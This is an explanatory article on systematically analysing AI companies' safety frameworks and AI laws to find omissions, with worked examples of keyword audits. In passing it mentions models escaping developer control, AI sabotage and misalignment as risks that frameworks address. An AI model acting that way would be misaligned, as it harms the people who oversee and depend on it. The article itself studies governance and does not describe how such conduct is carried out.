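# Systematic text analysis for finding what AI safety policies omit

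## The documents, and the ways they can leave something out

Systematic text analysis of AI safety policies means reading companies' safety documents and governments' AI laws under fixed rules, usually against a list of what they should contain, to find what they leave out. Researchers and campaign groups do this because they have few alternatives. They can seldom watch a company test a model, but they can read what it has published about testing. How much they learn depends first on the kind of document, because an omission has different consequences in a company policy, a test report and a statute.

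### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Many frameworks are built around if-then rules: if tests show that a model can do X, the company will put safeguard Y in place, or stop. The company writes the policy itself, for regulators, investors, business customers and the press as well as for its own staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists seven titles for these documents, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework", so anyone who collects them by title will miss some.

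A company publishes a model card with a particular model to report that model's tests, limits and safeguards, whereas in a framework it makes promises about its models in general. Long model cards are called system cards. If a card has no result for a biological-weapons test, a reader cannot tell whether the company skipped the test or ran it and did not publish the result.

Legislatures and agencies make laws and regulations, which bind the companies they cover whether or not those companies agree. If a statute has no rule on some practice, the practice is generally lawful unless another statute forbids it, which is quite often the case.

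### From promise to legal duty

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI released a beta version of its own that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, AI companies from around the world agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a framework for severe risks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents by the evaluation nonprofit METR. Twelve companies had published one by the time Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks. The Seoul commitments gave no regulator the power to fine a company for breaking its promises or for making weak ones.

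California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the main duties fall on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally.

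The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. SB 53 also affects model cards, because developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and may include it in the card. For the largest companies, the report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

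All this determines the topics of a framework but very little of its content. One thin paragraph about outside assessors arguably counts as describing a company's approach to them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the act. They explain that the legislature left companies to design the practices because companies hold much of the technical expertise, and gave government the job of checking their claims. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

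Because a company is legally accountable only for the commitments it writes into its framework, it has a reason to leave some out. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher accuses Anthropic of acting on this incentive. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act. It is thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group, and a company could have innocent reasons for keeping a short legal text separate from a longer policy. Whatever the reason, a researcher who reads only one of the documents may report something as missing when it is in the other.

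New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The text on the New York State Senate website repeats California's requirement to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's attorney general will be able to seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois went further in July 2026 with an act that requires a yearly independent audit as well as a framework, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

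The European Union asks for the same documents in a different way. Its AI Act puts duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, offers one way to meet them. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies more of a framework's content than California's legislature did. Signatories must define and justify risk tiers, outline the mitigations for each tier, estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their models have reached so far, and include a changelog with every update to the framework.

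According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), signing the Code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only formal European standards can do that, and the Commission has not yet requested any for these models. The Act's duties for these models are compulsory. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they have applied since August 2025, and that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

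In the European system, the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, gets access to each signatory's unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, according to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code. This is a problem for anyone who studies published text, because a passage missing from the public version may well be in the AI Office's copy.

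California may yet decide what companies' frameworks must contain. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations that the state, not companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers, with compulsory independent testing. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also cites two recently signed laws, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors. The recommendations are not law, so in December 2026 a company in California still decides most of what its framework commits it to.

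### How a study finds an omission

Content analysis is a social-science method for turning texts into data using written rules. The rules specify what to look for and how to record it, explicitly enough that a second reader of the same texts should produce much the same record. A content analyst has to check every item in every document, whereas a lawyer or journalist reading closely notices whatever strikes them. Most content analysis counts what texts contain. Looking for what they omit is harder because there is no passage to quote.

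Stelling and colleagues followed the usual steps. They began with a reference list, the set of items to check each document against, which contained 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their corpus, the set of documents they read, was the twelve published frameworks. Some researchers then search for keywords, but Stelling and colleagues coded the texts, which means that a reader gives each passage a label or a mark under written rules. For each of the 780 judgements (12 frameworks times 65 criteria), they recorded a mark, the supporting quotations and their reasoning.

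They then combined the marks into scores, from which they inferred that current frameworks may help companies improve their own risk management more than they help outsiders hold those companies to account.

A mistake at an early step affects every step after it. Suppose a coder overlooks a paragraph about a whistleblower hotline. The company's framework gets a lower score, the company drops in the ranking, and a journalist who reads the ranking writes that the company has no hotline. Even when every earlier step is right, the conclusion about what a company does can be wrong, because companies have practices they never wrote down and don't follow all the ones they did. Stelling and colleagues list this mismatch between documents and practice first among the limitations of their study.

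### Six ways to leave something out

The simplest kind of omission is not mentioning something at all. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve frameworks for a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic's framework described a similar position in detail, three others mentioned a related role, and the other eight received no credit.

Other documents name an action without promising it. Most of the twelve companies attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as large as pausing development. This discretionary language causes trouble for simple methods, because a search for the word "pause" will find the passage and count the subject as covered.

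A company can also make a promise that seems firm but that nobody outside the company can check. Often the promise relies on a threshold, such as whether a risk is "severe" or "acceptable", without saying how to measure it. The problem becomes clear when someone tries to apply the wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

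A policy can set an exact, checkable threshold and still leave unclear which models it covers. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. The framework had apparently left room for that argument.

Drafters sometimes explain why they left something out. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and more legislation may then be necessary. That omission is hard to call an oversight. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, but the drafters gave no reason alongside that exclusion.

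An item can also disappear between versions. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. A reader needs the old version to learn that Anthropic once made this commitment.

A framework can also be missing entirely. As of March 2025, METR's index listed six organisations that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR listed neither among the published policies. An average score over published frameworks leaves out all eight organisations, so it probably makes the industry look better than it is.

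### Missing from which list?

Something missing counts as an omission only if there was reason to expect it. Safety frameworks don't contain parental-leave policies, for example, but nobody expects them to. In the cases above, the 65 criteria were the reason to expect a risk executive, the earlier version of Anthropic's policy was the reason to expect a pause, and what the six companies had agreed to in Seoul was the reason to expect frameworks from them.

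Let *R* be the set of items on the reference list and *D* the set of items that a document covers clearly enough to check. The omissions are the items in *R* that are not in *D*, written *R* \ *D*. Changing *R* changes the omissions, even when the document stays the same.

An imaginary framework might include neither a forecast of when the company's models will reach the next tier of risk nor an executive in charge of risk. Neither absence counts as an omission under the ten topics of SB 53, which include no forecasts and no particular post. The missing forecast is an omission under the European Code, and the missing executive is one under the criteria of Stelling and colleagues. Three researchers, each using one of these standards, could therefore correctly report different findings about the same framework.

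Lists also change between versions. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that match each measure in the third draft of the Code. The safety section of that draft had sixteen commitments and the final chapter has ten, so a company that fell short of the draft did not necessarily fall short of the text the Commission published.

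The harder disagreement is over how demanding a list should be. A company that adopted the best practice from all twelve frameworks would still score only 54% on the 65 criteria, so a low score may mean that the company lags behind its peers or that the whole industry's written policies cover less than aviation's do. Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they defend the list because the public may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other high-risk industries. Readers who do not share that expectation will not regard many of the missing items as omissions.

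## Deciding what a document should contain, and which documents to read

Researchers usually take their reference lists from older industries, standards bodies, experts, governments or the AI companies themselves, all of which have blind spots. If the people who wrote a list never thought of something, a researcher using that list will not notice when a framework omits it.

### Lists from older industries and international standards

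The most demanding lists of what a document should contain come from industries that have spent decades learning from accidents. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with what AI companies already do. Stelling and colleagues later based their criteria on this framework.

The central item is a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a company commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues want companies to state it as a probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then chooses a key risk indicator as a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator as a proxy for the protection, such as the share of malicious requests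 that the company's filters block. Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance and the two thresholds) determine the third.

A company that sets both thresholds has therefore accepted some level of risk, whether or not it says how much. Most readers would not notice that the number is missing, because the framework looks complete without it. Someone from aviation probably would, because the US regulator limits catastrophic aircraft failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind.

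That gap is harder to interpret. Campos and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet understand in detail how AI would cause harm in the real world, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a safeguard keeps risk below a given tolerance. A company might leave the number out to avoid being held to one, or because any number would be a guess, and its framework gets the same low mark either way.

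Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have turned much of the same experience into general standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), an Oxford memo, compares these standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The main standards it uses are ISO 31000 on general risk management, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 on writing safety into standards, and ISO 14971 on medical devices. For each of six parts of risk management, the memo describes what the standards specify and what the frameworks contain, without giving scores.

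The frameworks leave out some very basic things. Most do not define risk. They seldom explain why a threshold is set at a particular level, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most are also vague about, or omit, whether the people responsible for managing risk will get enough staff and money. Ziosi and colleagues note several times that companies may settle such matters internally.

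They also looked for topics that the frameworks cover and the standards omit, which few studies do. None of ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 explicitly covers reporting serious incidents, though some of the frameworks do. The standards rarely mention third-party testing. Guide 51 describes risk analysis in detail but has nothing like Microsoft's practice of running quick tests first and a deeper assessment if they show warning signs. A researcher who used only these standards as a reference list would never report that a policy lacks a channel for reporting incidents, which is a serious weakness in a list for AI.

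Even the choice of definitions can leave items out of a reference list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its definitions from ISO but sets aside ways of handling risk that do not themselves reduce harm, such as transferring the risk to someone else. That is reasonable for work on safety, but a reference list built on the same categories would have no item for insurance, so nobody using it would notice that a company had none.

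### Lists from experts, taxonomies and rival companies

Another option is to ask experts what a document should contain. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement. For several practices, including third-party audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities, 98% agreed. A researcher who reports that a framework lacks one of these practices can cite this survey if someone objects that nobody expects it.

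But experts who agree with nearly everything offer little help in deciding which omissions matter most. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised the agreement. Third-party audits are easier to support in general than when someone specifies what the auditors may see and who pays them. Respondents can also judge only what they know. When asked about enterprise risk management, a standard function in many industries, 25.5% answered "I don't know". Most respondents were specialists in AI safety and governance, and Schuett and colleagues suggest including people from aviation and nuclear power next time.

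At the end of the survey, respondents could name practices it had left out. They named 50, as many as the survey itself contained. Only two of these came from more than one person, so another 51 experts would probably have named a different 50.

Researchers who need a list of dangers instead of practices can use a taxonomy. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database that by March 2026 contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 subdomains from unfair discrimination to environmental harm. The average document covered only 8 of the subdomains, so a researcher who used a single document as a reference list would usually miss about two-thirds of them. Combining the documents helps a great deal, but it cannot add a risk that none of them mentions. Some risks were nearly left out, since only 3% of the documents mention the welfare of AI systems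 and 7% mention the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about how to assess risk, so their database can help a reader notice that a framework omits a risk but not that it lacks an audit. They also did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Meta's framework, for example, addresses cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, which all fall under one subdomain of the database. A checker that counted every other subdomain as an omission could report up to 23, including environmental harm and lost jobs, even though Meta wrote the policy for catastrophic risks.

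A company will find it harder to dispute a list of what its rivals already do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements across twelve frameworks. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, eleven describe security for model weights, and eight give conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI do not, and they would find it hard to argue that such conditions cannot be written when eight other companies have written them.

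However, a list drawn from peers' frameworks omits whatever every company lacks. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the same twelve companies had committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Broad items also hide gaps. METR counts all twelve companies as addressing accountability, but Stelling and colleagues gave eight of them no credit for having an executive in charge of risk.

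These lists are less independent than they look, so agreement among them about a gap is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Siméon Campos co-wrote the framework adapted from aviation, the 65 criteria and the Oxford memo. Peter Slattery, the risk database's first author, also worked on the memo. Stelling and colleagues note that many of their criteria include practices that did well in Schuett's survey. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, which then came third of twelve in their ranking. They disclose this, and G42 may just have taken good advice. If this fairly small circle of people has overlooked something, it is probably missing from all of their lists.

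### A government list, and why 82% became 34%

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit. The document groups 42 practices under nine headings, from securing model weights to labelling AI-generated content. Companies already followed some of these practices, and academics and civil society had proposed others. The government called the document a potential menu, made nothing in it compulsory and warned that there were valuable measures nobody had considered yet.

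On the same day, six companies published safety policies at the government's request. In a rapid review on the website of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues checked the policies against the list. Fifteen people gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it may have met and 0 for each it failed to meet. At least two people scored or checked each mark. Anthropic got 82% of the 84 available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

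The reviewers concluded that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices. This is a slightly loose reading of their own scale, because practices a company may be meeting also earn points. A score of 82% is about 69 points, which a company could get by clearly meeting 34 practices and maybe meeting one more, or by clearly meeting 27 and maybe meeting the other 15. Anthropic, which scored 82%, therefore clearly met between 64% and 81% of the practices.

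Some of the missing points had little to do with safety. Anthropic lost marks on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. Microsoft lost marks on scaling because it referred readers to an unfinished OpenAI policy. Other gaps look more informative. No company met the practices of inviting outsiders to assess its training data or preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by getting ready to withdraw a model quickly. Every company met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which suggested to the reviewers that the item was too vague.

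How closely someone reads matters as much as the list. The reviewers praised Anthropic's section on scaling because no other company had published a policy on the subject. In 2024 *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared that policy with the government's guidance on scaling in more detail. One of its main recommendations was that Anthropic define risk thresholds that others can verify. The guidance had already asked for thresholds specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had reached them.

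When Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks a few years later, Anthropic got 34% and Microsoft 18%. Almost everything about the two exercises differed, so these scores are not evidence that standards collapsed.

In 2023 the companies described their policies in nine areas at the UK government's request, and the reviewers then scored them on practices in those areas. The companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had written their frameworks to meet the Seoul commitments, and nobody had asked them to address the 65 criteria. Those criteria were also harder to meet than the 2023 list, which the government had taken partly from what companies were already doing. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that the industry does not yet meet.

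The scales differ as well. A company that made a vague, partial statement on every item would have scored 1 point out of 2 on each in 2023, or 50% overall. Stelling and colleagues give 25% for an item that a framework partially addresses with limited information, and 10% for one that it barely acknowledges. The same text could lose half its score or more because of the difference in scale alone. To find out whether policies have improved since 2023, someone would have to score the old and new documents using the same list and scale.

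### Frameworks alone, or everything a company publishes

A researcher who has listed what a document should contain still has to decide which documents to read. For their first ratings in 2024, SaferAI's researchers read everything companies had made public, including model cards and research papers. For the later study, they read only safety frameworks. They gave three reasons: a framework is a formal commitment, while a paper may describe something done once; some companies publish far more than others; and model cards vary a lot in depth, even within one company.

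Their example of the first problem is a 2022 paper in which Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, the search for dangers that nobody has specified in advance. If Anthropic's current framework doesn't mention the practice, a study of frameworks will record an omission, even if the company still does it every month. A study of all public documents will count the practice as covered because of the 2022 paper, even if the company stopped in 2023. I wouldn't trust either result as a description of what Anthropic does today, though the first fairly describes what it has promised.

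Reading everything a company publishes tends to hide omissions at large companies, because more documents give more chances for a passing mention. Suppose that each document has a 5% chance of mentioning some practice in passing. A company with 10 documents then has a 40% chance of at least one mention, and a company with 60 documents has a 95% chance, even if both behave the same way.

The choice of documents can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, while broader assessments also cover things like safety research and model cards.

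It is also getting harder to say where a framework ends. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to also publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic says that its safeguards against weapons misuse may change and that it will publish updates in the risk reports. A researcher who reads only the policy may mark those safeguards as too vague to check, even if a report gives the details. It seems sensible to read any document that a framework requires the company to publish, but to record its contents separately, since Anthropic, for example, says that its roadmap's goals are not hard commitments.

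### Companies with no document, or with two

The twelve companies scored by Stelling and colleagues have a median of 18%. Counting the six Seoul signatories without a framework as 0% each would lower the median across all eighteen to about 13.5%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one mixes weak documents with missing ones, so it is clearer to report the two groups separately. DeepSeek and Alibaba are a different case because they had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

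Whether a company counts as having a document can depend on the corpus. Inflection AI, one of those six signatories, has no document in a study of Seoul frameworks but has one in a study of all public policies, because the UK government's web page of 2023 policies includes one from Inflection. The 2023 reviewers did not score it. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release from the day the policies came out, names only the six companies they did score.

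Anthropic presents the opposite problem. It has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Anthropic said it would also use the compliance framework for legal requirements other than SB 53, while the voluntary policy would describe what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. In the current version of the voluntary policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the policy focused on the most important measures and not expand it to cover every legal obligation.

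According to METR, the version of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in force in December 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research and cyber operations. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Someone who read only the voluntary policy might have reported that Anthropic had no policy on AI sabotage. This would have been a false absence, which is when a researcher reports something as missing although the company has published it. Reading the compliance framework alone would have meant missing the safeguards that the voluntary policy then required at its thresholds.

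The two documents use the term "catastrophic risk" differently. In the voluntary policy it has its plain meaning, roughly a threat to human existence or to the stability of the world. Anthropic addresses the SB 53 definition in its compliance documents. A researcher who searches both for the phrase will find passages about different things.

Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, which suits a study of what companies say they will do. A researcher who wants to know which commitments California could fine Anthropic for breaking needs the compliance framework instead. A researcher has to read both before claiming that Anthropic has published nothing on a topic. Merging the two would be a mistake because it would create a policy Anthropic has never published, with the detail of the voluntary policy and the legal force of the compliance framework.

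### Languages and dates

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them, so their finding that few documents mention AI welfare applies only to documents in English. Three of the six signatories without a framework (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) are Chinese, as are DeepSeek and Alibaba. A researcher who searches only in English can report only that these companies have no framework in English. A careless translation can also turn "should" into "must" and make a discretionary sentence look like a promise.

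Policies can also change after researchers collect them. Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and the end of 2025, then five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 and stopped collecting documents before version 3.0 came out, so their 34% score applies to a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

Studies published only two months apart can also use different versions of the same policy. The Oxford memo of October 2025 cites version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, while METR's comparison of December 2025 uses version 3.0. If the memo reports an omission that the comparison does not, Google DeepMind may have filled the gap between versions. Researchers can avoid this confusion by setting one cut-off date for all companies, giving the version number of every document, and keeping copies, since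 companies often replace the old file at the same web address.

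## Searching for keywords

Once a researcher has a reference list and a fixed set of documents, the easiest way to look for omissions is a keyword audit. The researcher searches the documents for chosen words and treats their presence or absence as a sign of whether each document covers a subject. The search takes minutes, but choosing the words and checking what they missed take much longer, so researchers may be tempted to rush both.

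### A constructed example

Suppose a researcher wants to know which companies' policies address internal deployment. The first step is to write down a definition. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as making a system available for use "exclusively within the developing organization". This includes a model used only to write the company's own code, but not one that customers can also use.

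A definition also helps the researcher notice texts that cover the subject without naming it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists US state bills that define a "deployer" as an entity "using" an AI system. Read broadly, those words cover a company that uses its own model, even if the phrase "internal deployment" never appears.

The researcher then makes a list of words, searches for them, reads every hit in context, and reads at least a sample of the documents with no hits. Finally, the researcher reports precision, the share of hits that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found.

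In an invented example, 9 of 12 policies address internal deployment. The exact phrase "internal deployment" appears in 5 policies, and 4 of those address the subject. In the fifth, the phrase appears only in the sentence "This policy does not apply to internal deployment." Searching for the phrase therefore has a precision of 80% (4 of 5) and a recall of 44% (4 of 9).

A researcher who stopped at the keyword search would report that 7 of the 12 policies don't address internal deployment. But 5 of those 7 (71%) do address it, so they are false absences. One uses the phrase "internally deployed", another uses "internal use", and a third refers to "agents in our research cluster". The fourth has its rules in a table saved as an image, and the fifth is a translation that uses "in-house operation".

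Suppose the researcher adds the wording of the first three to the search. The longer list finds those policies, but it also matches an irrelevant policy whose footer reads "approved for internal use and publication". The search now matches 9 policies, 7 of them relevant, so precision and recall are both 78%.

| What the researcher does (constructed example) | Policies reported silent | False absences | Share that are false |
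|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "internal deployment" | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Also reads every hit | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Uses the longer list instead | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Uses the longer list and reads every hit | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Reads all 12 policies | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Reading the hits removes false matches but doesn't find policies the search missed. The longer keyword list cuts the number of false absences from 5 to 2, but the share of reported absences that are false barely changes because the search also reports fewer absences overall.

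The share also depends on how common the subject is. Let *p* be the share of documents that address it, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of irrelevant documents that the search hits anyway. The share of reported silences that are false is then

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

For the phrase "internal deployment", *p* is 75%, *r* is 44% and *f* is one in three, which gives 71%. If only 10% of policies addressed the subject, the same search would give about 8%. Keyword audits are therefore least reliable for subjects that most companies cover, which are also the subjects where a company would be most embarrassed to be singled out as silent.

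With only seven apparently silent policies, the researcher should read them all. Only two are truly silent, so a random sample of three would always include at least one false absence. But recall estimated from that sample could be anywhere from 36% to 63%.

In a larger corpus, the researcher may be able to read only a sample of the documents without hits. Suppose 300 documents have no hits, and the researcher reads 60 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. That is reassuring, but the other 240 could still include quite a few relevant documents. If 13 of the 300 addressed the subject, a sample of 60 would miss all 13 about one time in twenty.

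### Why searches go wrong

Synonyms are the most obvious cause of false absences. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Coghlan, Parker and Lederman, 2026) gives several examples from documents about AI and animals. The EU's Code of Practice refers to risks to "non-human welfare", and the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian set of principles, refers to the well-being of "all sentient beings". A search for "animal" would miss both passages.

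Broader keywords cause the opposite error. The OECD's AI principles mention "people and planet", and the Australian government's mention "environmental wellbeing". Coghlan and colleagues point out that such wording could include animals but is also compatible with ignoring them. Adding "planet" and "environmental" to the list would find more documents, but a match would be weaker evidence that a document covers animals.

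Vocabulary also changes over time and differs between groups. The European Code uses "systemic risk" where California's legislation uses "catastrophic risk", and the two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. A researcher who searches for only one of them may be measuring which regulator a company had in mind when it wrote its policy.

Some words have several meanings. In an AI document, "environment" may mean nature, the software a model runs in, or the simulated setting where a developer trains it. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards*, discuss a guide to automated driving that mentions natural landscapes and environmental conditions. Its writers were concerned with whether the car could cope with its surroundings, not with the harm it might do to them.

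Keyword hits in negated statements and boilerplate are mostly false. A policy that explicitly excludes internal deployment contains the keyword but does not cover the subject. It belongs in its own category in the results, separate from policies that never mention internal deployment, because the company has disclosed the omission. Boilerplate includes footers, glossaries and reference lists, where the only hit may be in the title of a paper that the company cites.

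File formats can cause a search to miss words that are in the document. A scanned page or a table saved as an image may contain no searchable text, and PDF software can split a word in two at the end of a line. A simple test is to search each page for a word that is plainly visible on it. If the search misses that word, finding no matches for other words on the page doesn't show that they are absent.

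Two translators may also choose different English words for the same Korean or Portuguese term, so it is safer to search the original with terms chosen by someone who reads the language. Rigley and colleagues instead left out foreign-language documents, as the AI Risk Repository did.

### Finding words that nobody thinks of

People are surprisingly bad at making keyword lists. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) asked 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates, for words that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the tweets. The median person listed 8 words. Together they listed 149 words, but 66% of these appeared on only one list each. In the same exercise on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the median was 7 words, and 59% of the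 words appeared on only one list each. No two people gave the same list.

The participants would have recognised most of these words if shown them. King and colleagues explain the failure to recall them with psychological research on memory, in which seeing one word from a set helps people recall others, but seeing more than a few makes the rest harder to recall. A team that writes its list together on a whiteboard may therefore do worse than one whose members write separate lists and then merge them.

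The choice of keywords can change a study's conclusion. King and colleagues collected tweets with each participant's Boston list and measured how positive or negative the tweets were. Some lists made people seem extremely negative in the month after the bombing, and others made them seem fairly positive, because some participants had thought of words about the attack and others of words about community spirit.

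King and colleagues address this problem by having software suggest keywords and people choose among them. The researcher starts with a set of example documents that are definitely about the subject and a larger set to search. A program called a classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, then predicts which set each document in the larger one came from. If it wrongly assigns a document to the example set, that document probably resembles the examples. King and colleagues recommend using several classifiers and keeping any document that at least one of them gets wrong in this way.

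The software then looks for words that are more common in the documents it kept than in the rest. If a word appears in 5 of 10 kept documents and 15 of 50 others, it goes on the list of promising words, because 50% is more than 30%. A second list contains words typical of irrelevant documents. The researcher picks from both lists, adds the useful words to the search, and runs the procedure again.

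King and colleagues ran the software once on the Boston tweets, with nobody choosing among its suggestions. Its top 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words that all 43 people produced together, and generally much higher precision. But it also put "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, on the list of words typical of irrelevant tweets. Anyone who had followed the news would have corrected that, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

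This test used thousands of short posts, whereas a study of safety frameworks may have a dozen long documents. A researcher could adapt the method by treating each paragraph as a document. In the constructed example, the researcher would use the relevant paragraphs from the first four policies as examples and search all the remaining paragraphs. The search might well find the phrase "internal use", but it could not find words in a table saved as an image.

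### Nonhumans in AI ethics statements

The philosopher Andrea Owe and the risk researcher Seth Baum examined how often people in AI ethics consider nonhumans, such as animals, ecosystems and AI systems themselves. In *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe 2021), they looked for moral consideration, which means actively valuing nonhumans for their own sake. A text can lack moral consideration by denying that nonhumans have such value or just by failing to recognise it.

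They applied the test to four collections of material. They found no attention to nonhumans in:

- 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles (90%)
- 40 of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence (89%)
- 38 of 44 chapters in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (86%)
- 13 of 17 chapters in the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (76%)

In the two books, the only nonhumans to get dedicated attention were AI systems.

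Owe and Baum took the 84 sets of principles from an earlier survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues and the 45 projects from one by Baum. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the United States and the United Kingdom together account for about 40% of the documents in Jobin's survey, so the figure for the principles is weighted toward those two countries.

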